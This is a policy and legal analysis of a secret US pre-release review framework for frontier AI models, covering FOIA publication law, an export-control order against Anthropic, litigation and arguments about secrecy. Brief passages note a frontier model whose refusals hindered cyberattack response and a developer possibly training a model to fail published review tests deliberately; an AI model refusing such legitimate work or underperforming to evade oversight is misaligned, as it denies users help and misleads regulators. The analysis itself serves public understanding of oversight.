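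Similar criticism comes from the other side of politics. Nolan quotes Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, who calls the process a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" and expects it to be more arbitrary and burdensome than the Biden administration's approach. Lawyers were more cautious. In June Ropes & Gray (2026) suggested that the review periods, the class of trusted partners and a new clearinghouse for software flaws "could harden into de facto compliance expectations". According to Mondaq, the order stops short of mandatory approval but seems intended to produce a similar result.

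The two sides are partly answering different questions. The disclaimer limits what officials can do under section 3, but not what Commerce can do under export-control law. So the order can be voluntary while a developer that refuses still has reason to fear a binding order from another department.

A case in which a developer declined the review and released its model anyway would settle the matter, because it would show whether the developer suffered for it. The Anthropic case doesn't quite do this, because Anthropic had cooperated with testing before release and reportedly refused only to withdraw a model already on sale. The Center for American Progress is certain that OpenAI took note of what had happened to Anthropic. OpenAI very likely did, but Altman's message shows only that he disliked the request and accepted it. He may also have wanted good relations with a large customer, or shared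 some of the government's concern about hacking.

Still, OpenAI held back a finished product until officials agreed to a wider launch, so the critics' description fits the events of June and July better than "voluntary" does.

The Center for American Progress, one of the critics, accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, and allows that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It wants Congress to grant a temporary power with mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. It also worries that, without public rules, officials could secretly give one political party early access to a new model before an election and refuse the other. The example is hypothetical, but the order's text on trusted partners would not prevent it.

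### Unequal access to the text

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had the most access to the framework, since they could suggest changes while it was still a draft. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, also lists Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia among the companies that know the details. The White House official said the administration was engaging with "many more" partners than the three that commented on the draft.

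Axios reports that officials share the details only with participants. If so, a developer outside the scheme must join, or at least start talks about joining, before it can read the terms. Semafor expected that companies without a briefing would face a complicated choice about whether to opt in.

Smaller and open-source developers told Nolan they also fear that customers will come to prefer closed models that seem "government-approved". A hospital might well pick a model that officials had examined over an equally safe one that they had not.

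The complaint is strongest for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The framework appears to leave these out, and companies that work with them are unsure whether they could submit one if they wanted to. Some people see the exclusion as an advantage, because companies trying to catch up avoid a possible month of delay. Others think losing an official review would hurt open-weight developers more than the delay would. Nolan adds that the exclusion covers the models Washington worries about most, the open-weight releases from the Chinese companies Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. Including them might not have achieved much, though, because the scheme is voluntary and a Chinese company is unlikely to hand an unreleased model to the NSA.

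Open-source interests were partly represented. Axios reports that staff from Nvidia, whose chief executive Jensen Huang advocates open-source AI, attended the August meetings, and that open-source models came up. But Nvidia is a very large company, so its presence is a poor substitute for that of a small laboratory.

Stan calls the secrecy an advantage for incumbents, the companies already in the lead. The size of that advantage depends on the competitor. A developer whose models are years behind the frontier probably loses little by not reading rules that won't apply to it. A company just behind the leaders loses more, because it may be about to train its first covered model and has to set a launch date without knowing terms that its rivals have read. The leaders, however, bear the delay and the burden of the review itself.

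### The campaign for publication

In early August, five Democratic senators (Kirsten Gillibrand, Chris Coons, Mark Kelly, Adam Schiff and Mark Warner) warned the administration in a letter that companies and governments may turn to Chinese models if a "black-box" process can suddenly cut off access to American ones (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026). They expected the same result if American developers overcorrected out of fear of the process and made their models unreliable. They mentioned a frontier model whose refusals had hindered efforts to investigate and respond to cyberattacks. MeriTalk reports that they asked for a reply within 30 days and urged the administration to work with Congress on a "public, durable, and technically grounded" statutory framework.

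On 9 September a coalition of 28 organisations wrote to Trump, thanking the administration for its work on safe innovation and insisting that the framework "must be public". *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) describes the members as coming from both the left and the right. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a Washington policy group that wants enforceable federal rules for advanced AI, published the letter (ARI, 2026) and announced it in *More Than Two Dozen Organizations Urge White House* (Rocco). ARI had argued for publication more bluntly in August, in a post that Nolan quotes: "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work."

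Publishing the whole framework would leave two complaints unanswered. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, told Fortune that oversight belongs in a civilian agency, not "buried inside the national security apparatus". Hickok objects that the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress.

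*Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that two Democratic senators asked in October about the industry's influence on the framework. Three of the companies most likely to face review had edited the draft. Consulting them was not improper in itself, since Trump had told officials to design the framework with developers. But outsiders cannot see what the companies' edits changed without the draft and the final text.

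### The White House Accord

On 29 September, while the framework was still private, the administration made a public agreement with six companies, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Accord concerns how the companies control and audit their own models, whereas the framework concerns the government's access to models before release, so a company could keep every promise in the Accord and still not know whether its next model will count as covered under the framework.

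The administration and the companies announced the Accord's milestones on 3 December, four weeks before the deadline for hiring external auditors. Although some of the duties are vague, publishing them means that in January a journalist can ask each company who its auditor is. Journalists have no way to check, however, whether a company gave the government its last model for 30 days, for ten, or not at all, because neither side has to disclose this.

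On 13 October, two weeks after the Accord was signed, the administration had still not released the framework, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress analysis, lists several unresolved questions, including which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

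The question about foreign governments affects work already under way, since the UK's AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's models before their June launch. When Axios asked in August whether foreign governments could be trusted partners, the European Union declined to comment and the UK did not respond. A developer that has read the framework presumably knows whether it can keep working with the institute. The institute may have to learn this from the developer, if the nondisclosure terms allow it.

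## When an unpublished requirement is legally binding

A developer that has never read the federal framework may reasonably ask whether officials can still hold it to the terms. For general rules, American law has a fairly direct answer in the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), better known as the law that lets people request government records.

### Publication and actual notice

Section 552(a)(1) of title 5 of the US Code lists what federal agencies must publish in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal. The list includes substantive rules of general applicability, statements of general policy, and descriptions of an agency's formal and informal procedures. If an agency doesn't publish something on the list, the agency can't make a person follow it or use it to that person's disadvantage unless the person had "actual and timely notice" of its terms.

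Suppose the Commerce Department wrote a rule requiring a licence for every model above some level of hacking ability and gave copies to three developers, but did not publish it. The rule would bind those three once they had received it. Commerce could not penalise a fourth developer for releasing such a model without a licence. If Commerce then sent that developer a copy, the rule would bind it too, but only for later releases, because notice that arrives after a release isn't timely. Press reports about the rule would probably not count as notice, since a person must have notice of the actual terms.

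An individual order binds its recipient even more easily. A letter to one company is probably not a rule of general applicability, so Commerce had no duty under this provision to publish its June letter to Anthropic. Even if Commerce did have that duty, failing to publish would not have excused Anthropic, which had received the letter. The letter imposed duties only on Anthropic, so rivals, including those that had read the leaked text, could still sell similar models. FOIA also stops an agency from citing an unpublished order as precedent against a party that had no notice of it. This gives rivals only limited protection, because officials can send the next developer its own letter.

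Officials don't have to publish a general rule that they have properly classified, because FOIA's exemptions apply to the whole section, including the publication requirement in section 552(a)(1). A developer therefore can't use that requirement against a classified rule. Even for other rules, a developer can use the requirement mainly as a defence. In *Kennecott Utah Copper v. Department of the Interior* (1996), the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, held that FOIA doesn't authorize judges to order an agency to publish a rule in the Federal Register.

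### Consultation and "good cause"

Section 553 sets out the notice-and-comment procedure that an agency normally follows before issuing a binding general rule. The final rule must include a statement of its basis and purpose, and it usually takes effect at least 30 days after publication. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a study of how American courts might treat AI regulation, warns that this procedure may be too slow for a fast-moving technology.

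An agency can skip public comment if it finds "good cause", meaning that seeking it would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. Courts read this exception narrowly, but they have accepted it for security emergencies. In *Jifry v. FAA* (2004), the D.C. Circuit let aviation officials skip comment on rules for revoking the certificates of pilots they considered a security threat, because delay could have endangered aircraft and passengers.

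An agency with good cause can skip the consultation and the waiting period, but it must still publish the rule and state in it the agency's finding and reasons. If an agency with power over AI models had used this exception in June, every developer could have read the duty and at least a brief explanation of the danger.

Section 553 also lets an agency keep a proposal out of the Federal Register if it names everyone the rule would cover and gives each of them notice. This is impractical for restaurants or banks, but it might be feasible for frontier developers because there are so few.

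### The export-control exemption

Congress exempted export-control functions from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how agencies make decisions and how people challenge them, so Commerce did not have to show good cause in June. The exemption is in 50 U.S.C. 4821, part of the Export Control Reform Act, and covers sections 551, 553 through 559, and 701 through 706 of title 5.

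Losing sections 701 through 706 hurts a company most. These sections let people sue an agency for acting arbitrarily, for example by not adequately explaining its decision or by treating similar companies differently. Much of Anthropic's criticism of the June order was that it was arbitrary in such ways, and the exemption prevents suits under these sections on those grounds.

The list omits section 552, however, so FOIA and its publication rule still apply to export controls. Congress also preserved the right to an agency hearing before Commerce imposes a civil penalty. A company could therefore ignore a letter and contest it at the hearing, but few would risk criminal prosecution to do so.

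Courts can still hear constitutional claims and claims that Commerce exceeded its powers. In *United States v. Bozarov* (1992), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, allowed both kinds of claim under the previous export statute. The second kind is hard to win. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court limited such claims to cases where an agency acts entirely beyond its powers and violates a specific statutory prohibition. The textile company Changji Esquel had already failed to get an injunction under the Export Control Reform Act in 2022, when it argued that Commerce could not restrict exports to it over human rights abuses.

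The order to Anthropic was more open to challenge. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Commerce cited a rule about military intelligence in certain countries but applied the letter to foreign nationals from every country. The essay also questions whether using a model "releases" any technology, since a user never sees the source code or the weights (the learned numbers that make up the model). Commerce explained in 2016 that under its rules potential access to technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside those rules.

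Commerce's best reply is that access to a model may be nearly as good as a transfer if foreigners can copy its abilities through distillation, which means training a new model on its answers. But the Harvard Law Review essay notes that the rule on releases to foreigners inside the United States excludes object code, the compiled form of a program, even though an engineer can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it.

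In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) finds the order's legal framework plausible on its face. Weights are clearly technology, and some dangerous answers might count as information needed to develop or use controlled hacking tools. He is more doubtful about remote use. In January the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests many legislators thought existing law didn't cover it. Even a judge who agreed that existing law doesn't cover remote access might uphold the order, because a strained reading of "export" does not obviously violate a specific prohibition.

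No court decided the question. Legion LegalTech, a customer whose development team in Canada had lost access to the models, challenged the order. NDTV's *Legal Tech Firm Sues US Over Order Limiting Foreign Access* reports that Legion asked a federal judge in Washington to set it aside and that Anthropic was not a party. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that Legion claimed Commerce had exceeded the Export Control Reform Act. *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026) reports that Legion dropped the case within days of the order's end. The order lasted 18 days, and an emergency order that short can easily expire before a judge rules on it.

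### Fair notice and a fair hearing

Congress can exempt Commerce from a statute but not from the Fifth Amendment, which bars the federal government from taking liberty or property without due process of law. Under this guarantee, courts strike down a law as void for vagueness if ordinary people must guess what it forbids, or if it leaves officials free to enforce it arbitrarily. Courts apply this test more strictly to laws with criminal penalties and less strictly to business regulation, partly because a company can ask the regulator what a rule means.

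In *FCC v. Fox* (2012), the Supreme Court set aside indecency findings against broadcasters because the regulator had tightened its policy after the programmes aired. A developer could cite this precedent if officials penalised it for skipping a review it didn't know was required.

Fair-notice law would be harder to use against the June letter. The letter's main command was clear, and Anthropic could ask Commerce about doubtful points, such as whether answering a prompt counted as an export. Criminal liability also requires a wilful violation, which gives some protection to a company that makes an honest mistake. Anthropic's rivals, however, lacked a standard for predicting the next letter. Fair-notice law helps them little, because it mostly protects people from punishment for past conduct, and an "is informed" letter governs future conduct.

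Due process can also entitle a company to see and answer the evidence against it. The leading example is *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), which arose after President Obama ordered a Chinese-owned company to sell wind-farm projects near a Navy site in Oregon. A statute barred courts from reviewing the president's decision itself, but the D.C. Circuit held that the company should have had access to the unclassified evidence and a chance to rebut it.

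Anthropic could have made a similar argument, since officials had presented their evidence only verbally. But Ralls already owned its wind farms, whereas the Supreme Court has said since 1904 that nobody has a vested right to trade with foreign nations. Courts also let officials act first in an emergency and hear the company afterwards, and Anthropic's staff met Commerce officials three days after the letter. Mark and Scher consider the due-process risks of a licensing scheme for AI models negligible, though they advise regulators to define what entitlement a developer has and when it begins. A developer facing an improvised order with undisclosed evidence would have a better case than one under the scheme they have in mind, which Congress would have authorised.

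Judges differ on how far to trust officials about national security. Anthropic's challenges to the Pentagon's "supply-chain risk" designation produced opposite results within about a month. A federal judge in California found the designation baseless and unlawfully retaliatory (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). A divided D.C. Circuit panel then accepted the Pentagon's security grounds for excluding Anthropic's models (Law360, *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*). Those cases concerned what the Pentagon buys, so they don't settle anything about export orders, but they show how uncertain a developer's chances in court are.

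### An unpublished rule at the airport

American courts have considered whether the government can enforce a general security rule that the public may not read. In July 2002 John Gilmore, a software entrepreneur and civil-liberties campaigner, tried to board domestic flights without showing identification. Airline staff told him that the government required him to show it. The requirement was in a security directive to the airlines, and at first the government would not even confirm that a written rule existed. Staff at a second airline offered to let him board without identification if he accepted a more thorough search. He refused and sued, arguing among other things that a secret rule could not give him fair notice.

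The Ninth Circuit read the directive in private and ruled against Gilmore in *Gilmore v. Gonzales* (2006). It held that the vagueness doctrine did not help him because he faced no criminal penalty under the policy, which only kept him off the plane. He also had actual notice, since airline staff had told him what he needed to do.

The court's point about notice applies easily to Anthropic, which had a signed letter rather than an instruction from a ticket clerk, but its point about penalties does not, because Lutnick's letter threatened civil and criminal penalties. The cases also differ in a practical way that the court had no reason to consider. Gilmore knew exactly how to get on the plane and could have done so in a minute, whereas Anthropic knew how to comply with the order but not how to get its models back on sale.

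Whether the framework binds a developer depends on whether the developer has seen it. A developer that officials have briefed resembles Gilmore at the ticket counter, especially if it really can refuse a review without penalty. If officials haven't briefed the developer, it resembles a passenger whom nobody told about the rule, and *Gilmore* gives them no basis for holding it to the terms. Timing also matters, because a passenger who learns of a rule at the airport loses a flight, while a developer that learns of one at the end of a training run may already have made months of commitments to customers.

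### The European answer

The EU's Court of Justice reached a different result in another airport case. In September 2005 Gottfried Heinrich went through security at Vienna airport with tennis rackets in his hand luggage. Staff objected that rackets were on the list of prohibited articles. He boarded anyway, and they made him leave the aircraft. The list was in an annex to an EU aviation security regulation, and the European Commission had never published the annex.

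In *Heinrich* (C-345/06, 2009), the Court held that the annex had no binding force to the extent that it imposed obligations on individuals. The EU treaties required regulations to be published in the Official Journal, and people had to be able to find out exactly what their duties were. Staff had told Heinrich about the ban before he boarded, but this did not change the result. An American court would very probably have treated that warning as actual notice.

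If the EU adopted a general framework meant to bind AI developers but showed it only to the six largest, *Heinrich* suggests that it would not bind even those six. Under the American publication rule, a framework issued this way could bind all six, provided that the agency issuing it had the authority to do so.

The two systems are more similar on individual orders. Under the EU treaties, a decision that names its addressee takes effect when the authorities notify the addressee, so an EU version of the letter to Anthropic could bind the company without being published. *Heinrich* concerned only obligations on individuals, so it also did not rule out secret instructions to officials.

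### The lawsuit over the framework

Protect Democracy, an American non-profit, is trying to get the framework through FOIA. It sent requests to four agencies on 7 August 2026 and sued them in the federal district court in Washington on 1 September. The defendants are the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, the Treasury, and two White House offices, the Office of Science and Technology Policy and the Office of the National Cyber Director.

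Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) claims that the agencies wrongly failed to speed up the requests and that they failed to produce the records. It asks for the framework's text, the participants, the terms and the legal basis, but not for the classified benchmark or its thresholds. The requests were urgent partly because legal protections for companies that share information about cyber threats were due to expire on 30 September, and Congress was deciding whether to renew them. GOLD EAGLE, the software-flaw clearinghouse created under Trump's June order, depends on those protections.

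According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, the agencies and Protect Democracy reached an agreement in September, but the administration then declined to produce the key documents. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reports that the government answered on 30 October with an index of the 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total, and withheld every page. As of 6 November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on whether the government was entitled to withhold them.

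| Records withheld | Exemptions claimed | What a judge might examine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", 7 pages, 31 July 2026 | 1, 3 and 5 | Whether officials properly classified it, and whether a final text shown to companies is still internal |
| Draft executive order on AI security, 7 pages, 24 May 2026 | 5 | Whether any part falls outside the privileges for drafts and legal advice |
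| 28 emails and letters to AI developers naming trusted partners, 46 pages | 1, 3 and 4 | Whether officials could release anything without revealing the companies' customer lists |

Exemption 1 protects properly classified information. In its letter, the government claims that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". This claim is surprising given the White House official's August remark about unclassified material. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) had also already argued that Trump's order made only the benchmark classified. Officials may have classified the text later, which the executive order on classification permits even after a FOIA request if a senior official is involved. Exemption 1 is probably the government's best ground, because judges usually defer to a sworn and specific explanation of why information is classified. If the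 exemption applies to the whole framework, the text also falls outside the duty to publish.

Exemption 3 covers information that another statute protects. The government relies on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects cyber-threat information that companies share with officials. It's hard to see how the Act covers seven pages of policy that officials wrote themselves, unless the text repeats something a company told them.

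Exemption 5 covers internal documents that would be privileged in litigation. The best-known privilege protects advice given before a decision, and the Supreme Court held in *NLRB v. Sears* (1975) that agencies can't use it to hide final policies that work as law. The government also claims a privilege for presidential communications, which can cover final documents. But in *Center for Effective Government v. Department of State* (2013), a district judge rejected that privilege for an unclassified presidential directive on foreign aid that had circulated widely among agencies. The AI framework has circulated even further, to private companies.

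The government has a reasonable case for using Exemption 4, which protects confidential commercial information. Officials say they derived the lists of trusted partners from customer lists that developers submitted in confidence. But that origin would not justify withholding the government's own criteria for choosing among those customers. Agencies must release any part of a record that they can reasonably separate from the exempt parts. According to the letter, no part can be separated, so to uphold the withholding, a judge would have to accept that even the rule for when the 30-day period starts is too sensitive to release.

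### Whether "voluntary" changes the answer

In response to the request for the framework's legal authority, the government identified only one record, the draft order of 24 May, which predates the framework by two months. On Protect Democracy's page about the case, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, Allen (2026) claims that the administration built the scheme without "legal authority of any kind".

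The administration can reply that it doesn't need a statute to accept voluntary help. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* agrees that only a mandatory permit scheme would need one, and predicts that courts would quickly block such a scheme without a statute. Calling the framework voluntary also makes it hard to challenge. Under *Bennett v. Spear* (1997), courts generally review an agency's action only if it is final and has legal consequences, and a developer that chooses to hand over its model has trouble showing any such consequences.

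Courts sometimes consider how officials use a document, not just what they call it. In *Appalachian Power v. EPA* (2000), the D.C. Circuit struck down a guidance document because the agency was treating it as binding in practice, even though it included a disclaimer of legal force. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission "advised" distributors that certain books were objectionable, and police officers then visited to ask what they had done about it. The Supreme Court saw this as coercion. *Bantam Books* was a free speech case, so a developer could use only part of its reasoning.

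A developer making this argument could cite David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser. In his account of the June dispute, as summarised by Rozenshtein, the binding order came after Anthropic refused an informal request. This is only indirect evidence of what would happen to a company that declined a review.

The leading developers may also have joined willingly. Just Security argues that they gain influence over the rules and protection from competitors. If so, the coercion argument is weak for participating companies, and people outside the scheme have the most reason to complain.

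Those outsiders can argue, without showing coercion, that calling a framework voluntary is not by itself a reason to leave it unpublished, because the publication rule covers general policies and informal procedures as well as binding rules. Suppose a developer that has never seen the framework's text releases a model without review, and Commerce responds with an export order. The developer could say that officials used an unpublished policy against it. Commerce would answer that it acted because the model was dangerous, not because the developer missed the review. Without the framework's text or Commerce's reasons, the developer would struggle to prove otherwise.

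## What confidentiality protects

The government has withheld every page of the framework, but winning a Freedom of Information case would only establish that it is legally allowed to. Whether secrecy makes anyone safer depends on which part of the requirement officials withhold and how publishing it would cause harm. Officials have several good arguments for secrecy, but most apply to only some parts of a requirement and weaken over time.

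### Unrepaired weaknesses

If officials order a developer to fix a jailbreak and publish the order with a description of the technique, anyone who reads the order can use the technique until the developer finishes the repair. With ordinary software the danger lasts longer, because attackers can exploit a published flaw against everyone who hasn't installed the patch. The clearinghouse in Trump's June order is meant to manage this period. Under the Federal Register text, it confirms software flaws, sets priorities for repairing them and coordinates the distribution of patches. It would do more harm than good if it announced each flaw as soon as it learned of it.

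This argument applies to the technical details in the government's reason and finding. In June the sensitive detail was Amazon's technique, and it made sense to keep that secret until Anthropic had trained its new classifier. But the argument doesn't explain why Commerce kept its letter private. According to Anthropic, the letter contained no specific details of the security concern, so publishing it would not have helped anyone repeat the technique.

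If officials give a company two weeks to repair a model that stays on sale, attackers can still learn from a published order where to look and how long they have. That risk could justify keeping even the duty secret for those two weeks. It matters little for the June order, because Anthropic took both models offline within hours.

Open-weight models are a harder case because the developer can't repair copies that people have already downloaded. Keeping a weakness secret until everyone is safe could mean keeping it secret forever, but the people running those copies need to know about it to protect themselves.

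### Tests that developers can train for

A developer that knows the questions in a test can train its model on the answers. It can also do this by accident, because it trains models on enormous amounts of internet text, which may include the test.

The best recent evidence comes from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems from public software projects. The model reads a description of a real bug and writes a fix, which hidden tests then check. OpenAI created the benchmark in 2024 and abandoned it in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the company used GPT-5 to question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the problems. Each could reproduce the original human fix, or exact details of the problem description, for some problems. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so for one problem when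 given only the problem's identification number. OpenAI also found evidence that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen in training.

This is a strong argument for hiding test items, meaning the questions, answers and marking scripts. Hacking tests pose another danger if published. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) warns that detailed offensive benchmarks could show malicious actors how to evaluate or improve their own systems. Automatically marked exercises are also convenient for training a model to hack.

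Secrecy alone would not have protected SWE-bench Verified, though, because its problems came from public code, where a model could have learned the fixes without seeing the benchmark. OpenAI now favours problems that experts write privately. Officials could keep such problems secret while they are in use, then publish them once they are retired, as examiners do with old exam papers. The test's existence can be public throughout. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Commerce Department's standards agency, launched a testbed in July that evaluates models on sequestered data.

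None of this evidence is about duties or triggers. A developer can't use memorisation to avoid a duty to hand over its model 30 days before release. Describing a trigger in general terms doesn't make it less effective either. If officials announced that they would review any model able to break into a company's network unaided, a developer could honestly avoid review only by making a model that couldn't do so, which is a result the officials would want. An exact pass mark is more sensitive, because a developer could train a model to score just below it while keeping most of its skill.

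The coding evidence also applies only partly to the NSA's test. Developers want high coding scores, and contamination inflates them. On the NSA's test, a high score brings a review and perhaps a delay. Accidental exposure to the questions would make a model look more dangerous than it is, which is the safer error. The more serious worry is that a developer could deliberately train its model to fail the published questions.

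### What a threshold reveals about intelligence

The NSA's view of which hacking abilities are alarming may reveal what the agency can do. If its benchmark left out an attack that outside experts consider dangerous, a foreign intelligence service might conclude that the NSA already had a defence. If the benchmark used a software flaw that nobody else had found, publishing the benchmark would take away the NSA's chance to exploit it. Semafor adds that the review could give the government a head start on offensive cyber capabilities and defences, which the government would want to keep private anyway.

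The evidence behind an order can be just as sensitive. Commerce justified its June letter by citing the risk that foreign military intelligence would use the models. An intercepted message could support such a finding, although nobody outside government knows whether one did in this case. If officials published such a message, its senders would change how they communicate.

The legal scholar Peter Swire offers a way to judge such claims in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004), which examines when disclosure helps security and when it hurts. One factor is how much an attacker learns from each attempt, as Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) explains. Swire thinks secrecy helps greatly with surveillance, where the people being watched may learn very little about the methods used against them. Such secrets can stay useful for decades.

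So officials may need to withhold the exact threshold, the test and the underlying intelligence for a long time. They don't need to hide the general subject, which Trump's order already names as "advanced cyber capabilities". De Mooy thinks they could also state in unclassified form which categories of capability count, what standard of evidence applies and how the NSA's director decides.

De Mooy would also publish the outcomes of reviews, which would help outsiders work out the secret threshold. Suppose outsiders score models on a public hacking benchmark, and officials announce that a model scoring 60 was not covered and one scoring 70 was. Readers would then know that the threshold lies roughly between those scores, and further announcements would let them narrow it down. They would learn only a level of ability, not which attacks the NSA can detect. Annual totals, which she also asks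 for, would reveal much less.

### Trade secrets

In *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*, Swire separates secrecy for security from secrecy for commercial advantage. The commercial argument is serious in a pre-release review, because a developer hands over its most valuable product and officials learn what the model can do, when it will launch and perhaps how the developer built it. If rivals might find out, the developer has good reason to stay out of a voluntary scheme, and the government would then not see the model before release.

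Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, weighs such information item by item. Training dates and computing budgets could help rivals guess a developer's release plans and costs, but schools, job centres and others could use the dates to prepare for a new model. For security measures, he suggests that the company say publicly that its protection meets its commitments and give the details only to its home government. Secrecy would achieve little for some other items, such as the largest computing clusters, which are hard to hide because satellite images can show their power supplies.

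Belfield takes his standard from the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies made in 2024. The companies promised public transparency except where it would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". Commercial sensitivity alone therefore does not justify secrecy.

Everything on Belfield's list is information about a company. Protecting it can justify withholding parts of a finding and sometimes part of the government's reason, but it can't justify withholding a rule that officials wrote for every leading developer. How long protection should last depends on the item. A launch date stops being secret at launch, while a method of preparing training data may stay valuable for years.

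### Emergencies

Consultation can defeat the purpose of an emergency order. If Commerce had proposed the June restrictions and invited comments for a month, foreign users could have spent that month exploiting the models in whatever way officials feared, or collecting the models' answers to train copies of them.

This is a good reason not to announce an order in advance, but it doesn't justify silence once the order is in force, when an announcement no longer gives anyone time to get around it. Publishing a letter takes minutes, though officials might reasonably need several days to prepare a public version of their evidence. De Mooy wants prompt public notice, with a stated basis, whenever a review leads to a restriction. The Center for American Progress would require disclosure whatever legal authority officials used, including export controls.

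The argument has no obvious application to the framework. Officials had 60 days to write it and consulted three developers along the way.

### Matching the arguments to the parts

| Argument for secrecy | What it can justify withholding | For how long |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Publication would reveal an unrepaired weakness | Technical details in the reason and the finding; occasionally the duty, if it points attackers to a model still on sale | Until the repair, or longer while users install it |
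| Developers could train for the test | Test items, answers and marking scripts; the exact pass mark in the trigger | While officials still use them |
| Publication would expose intelligence | The exact threshold in the trigger, the test, and the evidence behind the reason | While the source or method remains useful, possibly decades |
| Publication would expose trade secrets | The company's information in the finding or the reason | Until launch for dates and plans; longer for training methods |
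| There is no time to consult | Any part before the order takes effect; afterwards, only a detailed account of the reason | Hours for the order, days for the reason |

No argument supports keeping the penalty secret once an order is in force, and the duty needs to be secret only in unusual circumstances. A standing framework could therefore publicly state when the 30-day period starts, who can extend it and what happens when it ends. It could also state the general trigger. Axios reports that companies want to know early whether models in development are likely to be covered by the framework.

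Pieces of information that are harmless separately can reveal something sensitive in combination, as in the example of the published outcomes, so officials have reason to check them together before release. Officials could also cite this risk as grounds for withholding a deadline, but to justify that they would have to explain what an adversary might combine with it.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

In the nineteenth century, the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key, a secret value that users can change if it leaks. The American mathematician Claude Shannon later put this well-known principle as "the enemy knows the system". Hall, Mundahl and Park write in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* that the security community has for decades opposed the belief that hiding how a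 system works protects it from attack.

Kerckhoffs's principle is advice about design and doesn't require publication. An agency can assume that its enemies know its rules and still keep them secret. But if a review would stop working once developers read its rules, the principle implies that the agency should design a better one.

In the federal review, the duties, timetable and procedure correspond roughly to the system, and the test items to the key. The comparison works fairly well, because a rule that reviewers must log every access to a model is no weaker after a spy has read it, and officials can replace test items that leak, though writing good ones takes far longer than generating a new key.

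The comparison is much weaker for the safeguards on the models. A good cipher keeps only a short random key secret, and cryptographers have reason to trust the rest of the design because years of public attacks have failed to break it. An AI safeguard such as Anthropic's classifier has no equivalent key. It learned from examples what to block, and nobody can list all its weak points or fix them quickly. Amazon reported a way around one safeguard two days after Fable's release, despite the long search for jailbreaks beforehand. Publishing the full workings of the new classifier would probably make the next workaround easier to find.

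Hiding those workings may not help for long, because attackers can query a public model as often as they like. By Swire's measure, this case is nearly the opposite of surveillance, because attackers learn a little from every refusal. A few weeks' delay is still useful if the developer uses the time to improve the safeguard.

### An immature science

Another explanation for the secrecy, suggested by Semafor, is that officials don't yet have much worth publishing. Semafor compares AI today to the aeroplanes of the 1920s, which took decades of science and regulation to make safe. In this view, the private sector knows more about AI safety than the government does, and the framework mainly gives officials a head start on what is coming.

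Officials could make a stronger argument from the same premise. Even a provisional threshold, once published, might soon appear in contracts, insurance policies and foreign laws, and companies might advertise a pass as proof of safety. Officials would then find it hard to change the threshold if it turned out to be wrong.

The coding benchmarks show how immature the science is. To build SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had each of 1,699 problems reviewed by three experienced engineers. When it later audited 138 problems that one of its models often failed, it found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, mostly tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark from another company. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of that benchmark's problems are broken too, and withdraws the recommendation.

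The NSA has probably made mistakes too, since careful people made so many in coding benchmarks, where they could easily check answers by running the code. But outsiders could inspect those coding problems. OpenAI could audit another company's benchmark, and *SWE-bench Verified*, from the research group Epoch AI, now labels OpenAI's own benchmark "Flawed". Only people the government gives access to can audit the NSA's test. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and judges models against it, with no outside experts to catch errors.

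Immaturity therefore looks like a better reason to invite scrutiny than to avoid it. Semafor itself observes that safety evaluations rely on knowledge from past mistakes, and outside researchers can't learn from mistakes they never see. Officials could address the risk of a premature standard by calling the threshold provisional and announcing when they will revise it.

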